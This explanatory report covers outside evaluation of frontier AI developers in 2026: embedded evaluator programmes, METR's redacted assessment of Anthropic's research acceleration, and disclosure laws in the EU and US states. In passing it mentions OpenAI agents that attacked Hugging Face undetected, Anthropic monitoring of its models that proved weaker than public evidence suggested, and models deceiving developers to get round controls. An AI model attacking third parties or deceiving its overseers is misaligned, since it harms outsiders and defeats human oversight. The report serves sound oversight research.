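METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It can query versions of the model saved during the run and read records of what they did, and it chooses what to investigate within those limits. METR did not have this access to training when it investigated the Hugging Face incident, so OpenAI's programme is a considerable advance in this respect.

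Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting neural networks, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. This kind of white-box access was still mostly hypothetical for outsiders in January. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the extra help with interpretability, though such help is different from a check on the company.

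The table compares both programmes with the September promises.

| | Promised in September | Anthropic, October | OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Some of the resources researchers use, chosen for each assessment |
| Evaluators | A team inside each company | Six people from METR, besides work with other evaluators | Six people from Apollo, plus Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
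| Duration | Ongoing | Began by 15 October | Four months for Apollo's pilot |
| Subject | Safety practices, incidents, training and finished models | Risk assessments | Specific questions for each assessor, about training, internal use and monitoring |
| Contact with staff | That of an employee, on a literal reading | Workspace in the company's offices | Pre-approved staff for Apollo, others after it involves OpenAI |

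OpenAI's restrictions drew criticism within days. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the four could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

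These limits matter most for problems that nobody has thought to ask about. An assessor who wants to know what happened in one training run can learn a lot from the records. But as Von Arx pointed out, employees can tell outsiders what those outsiders are missing. An employee worried about management may not want the company to join the conversation, especially so soon after the dispute over Korbak's contacts with METR.

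OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. That is a reasonable defence of a first pilot, and the access to training records supports it. But the assessors do not have employee-level access, since an ordinary employee can message a colleague without asking permission.

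Mowshowitz reached a similar verdict. He was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners for valuable work, but judged that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment of 12 September. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, a claim he found plausible, and did not mention Altman's commitment. He took this as a sign that the company was retreating to the weaker pledge, though he hoped the pilot would be a step towards the stronger one.

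Anthropic's arrangement is closer to what Amodei promised, but it is harder to judge in detail because the account of day-to-day access comes mainly from Anthropic. Apollo, by contrast, has published some of the restrictions it works under at OpenAI. Even with access, different evaluators' results may not be comparable. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said on the day of Anthropic's announcement that inconsistent methods make comparison difficult and that repeating a test may require a model's weights.

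Both programmes still depend on the companies' consent. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

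## Who decides what evaluators may publish

On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic had become at improving its models. Anthropic had shown METR's staff a great deal of confidential data, but before publication it removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Readers therefore cannot see everything METR's conclusion rests on and have to decide how far to trust METR.

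### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps to build the next one, new generations could arrive faster than outsiders can assess them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

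*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling the access it got from Anthropic unprecedented. The access included measurements from several stages of training and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but that METR still received more than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

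Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Such an index also depends on an assumption about how difficulty varies between tasks, and METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 using other reasonable assumptions. Brinsa reports that most of those assumptions fitted the data about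 equally well.

Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Adding data on internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published with one of its Haiku models, to about 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that, from released models alone, someone could argue that progress had jumped once, when Anthropic's Mythos appeared, and had otherwise kept its old pace. The data on internal models makes a single jump harder to believe. METR was able to publish this part of its evidence.

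METR also estimated that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress has doubled, that most simply means it would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but much less certain about AI's share. Anthropic's staff did not agree about that share, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

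### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's consent, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR listed the important evidence in a table, separating what it could discuss from what it could not. The second group includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some of these redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

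In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) also identifies which conclusions lost their support. She works at METR but took no part in this assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The table below combines her account with those of Brinsa and Mowshowitz.

| METR's conclusion | What readers can see | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast | Index scores, including those of internal models, and METR's alternative calculations | A wide range of other evidence for the acceleration |
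| AI now causes most of the acceleration | Comments from staff and informal polls | METR's reasons for believing this |
| No bottleneck that METR observed would prevent further acceleration | The conclusion | The analysis of bottlenecks |

So readers can examine the first conclusion fairly well by looking for mistakes in the index or disputing its assumptions. For the other two, they have to rely almost entirely on what METR says.

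It is hard to tell how much the redacted evidence would help. METR's final range of 1.3 to 3 is only slightly narrower than the 1.1 to 2.9 that came from varying the assumptions behind the index. The hidden evidence may have made METR more confident that the acceleration was real without making it much more certain of the size. METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

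Anthropic also cancelled a planned part of the investigation, in which METR would have checked how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic did this midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Cancelling an analysis gives a company more control than redacting it, because the evaluator has no findings to publish. The public knows about the cancelled check only because METR disclosed it.

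### What an outsider could still work out

Cotra checked whether the published figures were consistent. A model's capabilities depend on both training compute and the quality of the algorithms. Suppose each had contributed one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To reach four units without faster growth in compute, algorithms would have to contribute three. Doubling overall progress therefore requires algorithms to improve more than twice as fast. Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 times is reasonable, but uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

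Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as time to think and write code. In her simple model the two matter equally, so with the same computing power, the speed of algorithmic progress, r, grows only with the square root of the researchers' effective labour, L:

r = √L, so L = r²

If r is between 2 and 3, AI must be multiplying the researchers' labour by 4 to 9. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises her estimate to about 10. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that their most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

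The two numbers are close, but this is weak confirmation. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain. She also started from METR's estimate of a doubling, so her calculation cannot show that the estimate is right. It could have exposed a problem if staff had said that AI made them only twice as fast, because it would then have been hard to explain how AI could have doubled the pace of the whole company. Readers could make this check because METR was allowed to publish the polls, but they have no similar way to check its analysis of bottlenecks.

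### Two versions of the August report

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. In August, Anthropic published a Risk Report, its assessment of whether its models could cause a catastrophe. According to Benzinga's (2026) summary of the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but did not believe it was yet twice as fast. The company was less confident of this than before because its models were nearing the top of its most concrete tests.

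The private version was less reassuring, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

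The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two. But it would have been just as accurate if the figure were 1.3, and the difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. As Cotra describes the policy, the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Only readers of the private version would have learned that Anthropic was too close to the threshold for anyone to be sure which side it was on.

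In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company already had. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had crossed its early warning threshold by then.

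An earlier review for METR found a similar gap on a different subject. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed whether Anthropic's models might cause serious harm by pursuing aims the company did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

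The internal version they read contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one. The examples led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version describes that monitoring in a detailed appendix, with a section on its limitations, so even a careful reader would have had little reason to suspect anything important was missing.

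In both cases the private evidence was more worrying than the public evidence. Two cases are too few to show that Anthropic generally withholds bad news, and METR would naturally point out such differences. But the cases do show that a company can mislead readers by omission, even when every statement it publishes is true.

### A veto that Anthropic did not use

Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the October review or to veto its publication, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after feedback from the company but did not alter their conclusions.

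Anthropic therefore had more power over the October review than METR describes it having over the November assessment, but used that power less. This is probably because the October review was lightweight and relied only on the internal Risk Report, so it contained fewer secrets worth removing. If so, companies will want to redact more as evaluators see more, and readers may find the most thorough investigations the hardest to check.

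A company's power to veto reviews can affect what the public learns even when it lets a review through. Readers see only the reviews the company allowed, so they can't tell from these whether it blocked others. Evaluators who know that a company can block publication may also soften their criticism in advance. Jurkovic and colleagues criticized the Risk Report harshly, which suggests that little softening happened in October.

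The reviewers expected different terms in future. Three days after their review appeared, a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), reported that Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analyses under the arrangement that gives six METR evaluators employee-like access. Removing the veto guarantees that the public will see a conclusion, but the reasons for it may still be withheld, as METR's November assessment showed.

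### What "editorial independence" covers

In September, Amodei promised to let evaluators into Anthropic and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised its assessors "editorial independence". But in October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the discussions.

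Those people said the companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would carry secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Either measure might reduce leaks, but employees may be less candid with an evaluator when a colleague is listening. The bar on working at two companies would make it harder to compare developers, and an evaluation group with few specialists would have to divide them among the companies.

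Another person, who knew about the companies' past dealings with evaluators, told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. The November assessment is an extreme example. If METR explained exactly where AI had sped up Anthropic's research and what still slowed it down, the public could better judge how soon AI might take over most of the work, but a competitor could use the same explanation to decide what to automate next.

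Amodei's promise covered "key findings", and METR published its highest-level conclusions freely. On a literal reading, Anthropic kept its promise, although it removed most of the best evidence. Someone who heard the promise in September would probably have expected more. OpenAI's phrase, editorial independence, is broader but just as unclear about whether an assessor can decide which confidential facts to print. In June, before either promise, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol.

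A company can also limit what evaluators publish by limiting what its employees tell them. The October dispute over Korbak, Wang and Balesni is relevant for this reason. OpenAI blamed a breach of its confidentiality rules, while the three researchers blamed retaliation.

Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the three disclosed and what OpenAI had authorised. If the researchers are right, a promise of editorial independence is worth less than it appears, because evaluators can't publish what employees were afraid to tell them.

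### Anthropic's case for trusting evaluators

Anthropic presents deep access for evaluators as a substitute for full publication, with the evaluators sharing "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. It says evaluators need expertise in how tests of advanced models can go wrong, and independence from the company, which means holding no shares in it and not depending on it financially or operationally.

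Financial audits work in a similar way. Investors read the auditor's opinion without seeing the client's invoices, and they usually accept that. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, defended the November redactions on grounds like those the company had given METR. Brinsa reports that McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that the redactions made its work harder to check, but argued that other labs could learn from the details how to go faster.

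Under this approach, outside readers can check who the evaluators are, who paid them and what conflicts of interest they declared. For example, METR disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Readers can also compare the evaluators' conclusions with the company's public claims, which is useful because METR's "about twice" was clearer than Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2". But readers cannot check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence.

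METR's independence is also limited by its need for access to companies, and more disclosure would not change that. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it can't investigate Anthropic without the company's cooperation. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### Cotra's case for evidence transparency

The comparison with financial audits is weakest on standards. An auditor's opinion has a definite meaning because accounting rules specify what the auditor had to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no comparable rules exist for the risk of losing control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine its developers, and the companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to confirm or refute. She therefore thinks evaluators should act more like scientists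 investigating an open question than auditors certifying a claim.

Scientists normally show their evidence. Under Cotra's version of this norm, which she calls evidence transparency, evaluators should publish as much as possible of the empirical evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie about what they saw, but they could decide for themselves what it meant.

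The first of her three reasons is that companies would learn what their competitors do about safety in enough detail to try it themselves. Social and legal obstacles make it difficult for rivals to exchange information privately, so they learn about one another's work mostly from publications, which often lack the practical detail they need.

Publication would also let scientists outside the industry help set safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain than company employees from moving fast, so they would probably accept different trade-offs between safety and speed.

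Her third reason is that outsiders can't easily tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one when the evaluator publishes only a verdict. If evaluators have to explain their evidence and methods, other experts can find the careless ones, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring evaluators who go easy on them.

Cotra's first reason conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting. She wants competitors to learn from the evidence, which Anthropic wants to prevent. But they will often have different information in mind, since copying a good monitoring system does not make a rival's model more capable. Evidence transparency should therefore usually be possible for work on monitoring or past incidents, though a company may need time to fix a weakness before evaluators describe it. Anthropic's objection is considerably stronger for research speed, because much of that evidence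 would show rivals how to speed up their own research.

Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time will always leave gaps. She points to the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She thinks anyone who reads that account carefully can interpret the incident about as well as she can. Outsiders could not rerun the analysis, but they could dispute METR's interpretation of the events it described. Readers of the November assessment can dispute the interpretation of the index scores, but they can hardly do so for AI's share of the acceleration.

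### Disclosing that evidence is missing

METR's policy is to accept redactions as a compromise, provided it can disclose that they were made and tell readers whether its conclusions depend on the missing parts. This lets readers identify the weak points in the public argument. In November, METR said that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

The Wisconsin court in Eric Loomis's case used a similar remedy when it required every COMPAS report to carry a warning that the company had withheld its weights. Readers of such a warning know to be careful, but not how wrong the result might be. The notice from METR is more useful because METR's staff had examined the withheld evidence and could describe how it bore on each conclusion, whereas the sentencing judge had never seen the weights. Still, the notice works best when little important evidence is missing, because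 readers can't fill the gaps even if they know exactly where they are.

The rule also gives the company a reason to redact less. News coverage of the November assessment gave the missing evidence nearly as much attention as the estimate. If METR could not have mentioned the redactions, readers might have assumed that the index was the whole case, and some would have dismissed it as too weak. Mowshowitz infers from METR's wording that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. If so, the redactions make Anthropic's acceleration seem more doubtful to outsiders than to people who have seen the data.

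Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) came out in late September, before either company had started its programme, and asked how to make sure the promised access would produce useful results. The distinction in its title is useful for judging the announcements that followed. The news that six evaluators have desks and laptops at Anthropic lets outside readers check that the company has kept one promise, but it is not evidence that Anthropic's models are safe. The evaluators' access becomes a source of such evidence only when they publish something other people can examine.

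### A request from the House of Commons

Evidence that is too sensitive to publish could still be shared with a few more readers. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the unredacted version of METR's assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. She repeated that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

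Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He recognised the case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of the public version, but argued that this did not prevent Anthropic from giving it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He added that the company's reasoning reinforced his concern that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's distinction is sound. White's letter explains why rivals should not have the information, and a committee that kept it confidential would not give it to them. A committee would add some risk of a leak, and its members would need technical advisers to understand estimates of algorithmic progress. But if those advisers read the evidence and agreed with METR, the public would no longer depend on a single evaluator's judgement. In the United States, Mowshowitz wants Congress to go further and subpoena Anthropic, although he was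 willing to accept the redactions if that was the only way to get METR's assessment.

Byrne asked Anthropic to send the confidential copy by 11 December.

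## What the law makes developers reveal

METR needed Anthropic's consent to examine the company, but a law can remove that need. By December 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring frontier developers to disclose some information about their models, and the US government was testing models under a scheme it calls voluntary. Officials will learn a good deal from these laws and tests, much more than the public will.

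A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable care to protect. Publishing a trade secret destroys it, so lawmakers usually let companies leave trade secrets out of what they publish.

| Regime | What developers reveal | Who receives it | What they may withhold | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documents, summary of training content, serious incidents, and the model itself on demand | The public gets the summary, regulators the rest | Business secrets, from the public but not from the Commission | European Commission, with fines |
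| California SB 53 | Safety framework, report on each new model, serious incidents, risks of in-house use | The public gets the first two, a state emergency office the others | Trade secrets and details that affect security or public safety | Attorney General, up to $1 million per violation |
| California AB 2013 | High-level summary of training data | The public | No general exception for trade secrets | Attorney General |
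| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Framework and model reports like California's, serious incidents | The public and a new state office | Trade secrets and security details | The new office oversees enforcement |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Similar reports, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | The public and state agencies | Redacted parts of the audit report | Attorney General, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
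| US federal framework | Access to certain models before release, if the developer agrees | Federal agencies | Unknown, because the terms are secret | The order creates no formal penalty |

### Europe's power to demand the weights

Since August 2025 the AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Makers of the most capable models must also test them for "systemic risk", reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office can demand information about any of this. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls that power the foundation of enforcement, since a company that gives incomplete or misleading answers faces a fine.

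A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply with the law. Its signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators assess a model for systemic risk, unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Charnock and colleagues matched their three access levels to this code.

The AI Office can examine a model itself when the company's information is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of scientists, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the examination. The power applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, did not change this article.

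Article 92 mentions APIs and source code but not weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, lets the Commission ask for the weights, the computers that host the model, and the means to "inspect and modify the system state" while the model is running, which would cover recording and altering its activations. The Commission may also demand "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". This access is roughly what Amodei voluntarily promised in September and more than OpenAI provided in November.

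The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This protects the tests, because a company that could see them might train its next model to pass them.

Confidentiality rules and the Act's scope limit how much the public will learn this way. The experts must keep business secrets confidential, and if the Commission opens proceedings that could end in a fine, it may not disclose the secrets in its files. The Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, so one that a developer uses only in-house may fall outside it.

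Finding experts may also be difficult, because the Commission has to consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible test of independence, but it could count against the evaluators with the most relevant experience, since METR and Apollo have both worked at developers on agreed terms during that time.

### California's reports and their gaps

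The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, puts most of its duties on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. With every new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. It must also describe its approach to using such evaluators, but the law does not require it to hire any.

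Companies may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing what they are protecting, and keep the full text for five years. Unlike the passages missing from METR's assessment, these have perhaps been read by nobody outside the company. The Attorney General could sue over an unjustified redaction but would first need some reason to suspect one.

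The public learns least about models that a company uses only in-house. Companies send summaries of their risk assessments for these models to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish the assessments. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the removal of that requirement alongside a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

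Companies have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the definition is narrow. It covers catastrophic harm, as well as theft of weights or loss of control if either causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so it would probably count only under this last category, and lawyers could argue either way about whether it does. The public cannot read the reports, but from January 2027 the emergency office must publish an anonymised yearly summary.

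SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The ban could in principle deter misleading omissions. But it is unclear whether it would cover a statement like Anthropic's that its research was not yet twice as fast, because that statement was true and concerned the pace of research rather than catastrophe directly.

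### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

California's other law, AB 2013, covers training data, about which companies disclose very little. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must address twelve topics, including whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, according to a court's description quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

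Elon Musk's company xAI sued just before the law took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are valuable because they are not public. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that xAI relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution, which broadly restrict the government's power to compel speech, take property without compensation and enforce vague laws.

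On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026)). xAI appealed. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, told the appeals court that the law regulates only commercial speech, because it gives consumers facts that help them choose between products (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). Courts generally give governments more freedom to require factual statements about products than to require other kinds of speech. Twenty-eight scholars and civil society groups joined a brief supporting California (Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026)).

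CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* objects that a great deal of the material xAI claims as its own secret came from other people. This is a good reply to any claim that xAI owns the data, but a weaker reply to the claim that its selection of data is secret, because a recipe can be a trade secret even if anyone can buy the ingredients.

California's stronger argument is that the law requires so little. A rival could not rebuild a dataset from a high-level summary, and CAIDP notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply. But a summary this general is also of limited use to an auditor, who could not tell from it whether the data contained the questions in a particular test.

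### Audits in New York and Illinois

New York nearly became the first state to require audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a version of the act that required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report. They also had to make unredacted copies of their safety protocols available to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division.

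The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 is much closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two laws require identical frameworks and model reports. The signed version no longer requires an audit. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says negotiators quietly removed that requirement after months of talks heavily influenced by industry. The state could still tighten its rules, because a new office in the Department of Financial Services will have rulemaking authority, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

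Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Most of the industry lobbied against the bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Reporting and whistleblower duties begin in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028 as the start date for safety frameworks and audits.

Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* summarises the Act's audit requirements. Auditors must have proven expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts. They assess whether the company substantially complies with the Act and whether its internal controls work. The company then posts a summary and a redacted report and sends both to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General.

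An outside audit is an advance on a company's own account of itself, since someone independent of the company's staff will have checked it. But as the NYU centre points out, the audits test companies against their own standards, so a developer with a vague framework could pass more easily than one that promised a lot. The developer also hires its own auditor, the arrangement that Raji and colleagues warned about. The Act's ban on financial conflicts may help, but the auditor will presumably want to be hired again next year.

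### A federal test with secret rules

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the federal government another way to gain access to models. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough for the order to cover. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. The order allows nondisclosure terms and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

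The scheme soon looked less voluntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from the public. Later that month OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited until July for permission to release it broadly. The center is a liberal think tank and a firm critic of the administration, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that the government makes such decisions in secret and without clear authority from Congress.

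Agencies finished the framework around 1 August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK's AISI, which has tested American models before their release.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on 1 September for the US government's AI evaluation framework. The first batch of records was 132 pages long but revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides then reached an agreement, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government still declined to produce the key documents.

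Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) examines the government's letter of 30 October, which lists 30 records totaling 60 pages. One is the framework, which is seven pages long. Another is a draft executive order, which the government cites on its legal authority. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a model early. The government cited national security for withholding most of the records. It also cited the companies' commercial confidentiality for withholding the messages, because the partners' names come from the companies' customer lists.

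Some of the federal secrecy is easy to defend. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train on them and criminals might learn which weaknesses worried the government. Keeping the rules for taking part secret is much harder to defend. California publishes what it asks of developers while keeping some of their answers confidential. The federal secrecy is also uneven. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

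California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If an agreement under the framework counts as such a contract and bars a company from discussing its test results, the company might not have to publish them under the California law. Outsiders cannot check whether any agreement has this effect without seeing its terms.

### Which demands have become law

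Of the measures that accountability scholars and safety researchers want, the law most often requires public disclosure and incident reporting. Four of the six regimes require both in some form, although the incident reports go mainly to officials. One state will require independent audits from 2028.

California's SB 53 already protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal no longer has to prove the company's motive, and the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The law protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to outside evaluators, so someone in Korbak's position could not rely on this provision to defend what he told METR.

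Uninvited testers have gained the least. SB 53 gives them neither access to models nor protection from lawsuits. Signatories of the EU code promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test responsibly, but companies can choose not to sign it.

None of the state laws discussed here is designed to provide access to the model itself. An auditor checking a company's compliance in Illinois could do much of the work from documents and interviews, without access to the weights. The European Commission can demand white-box access for itself and the experts it appoints, but it may choose not to, and evaluators it has not appointed cannot use this power.

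## What would stay unknown if nothing were secret

If the European Commission demanded a frontier model's weights, training data and internal reports and published them, the public could know as much about the model as its developer does. That would settle many disputes between companies and evaluators. But nobody could yet explain why the model behaves as it does, because the published material would not include an explanation.

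### Three gaps in knowledge

Developers know more about their models than evaluators do, and evaluators know more than the public, but even developers do not know enough to vouch for their models. In October 2023, Anthropic said it understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly, since each neuron performs simple arithmetic, but did not understand why that arithmetic produced the behaviour people saw.

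| Gap | Example from 2026 | What could narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Between public and evaluator | Readers of METR's November assessment could not see its analysis of bottlenecks | Fewer redactions, or confidential copies for more readers |
| Between evaluator and developer | The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not search the training data | Deeper access, by agreement or by law |
| Between developer and model | OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face | Better methods for reading and testing models, and wider use of existing ones |

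Disclosure can give outsiders the knowledge a developer has about its model, but not the knowledge the developer itself lacks. It may let more people work on what the developer doesn't understand.

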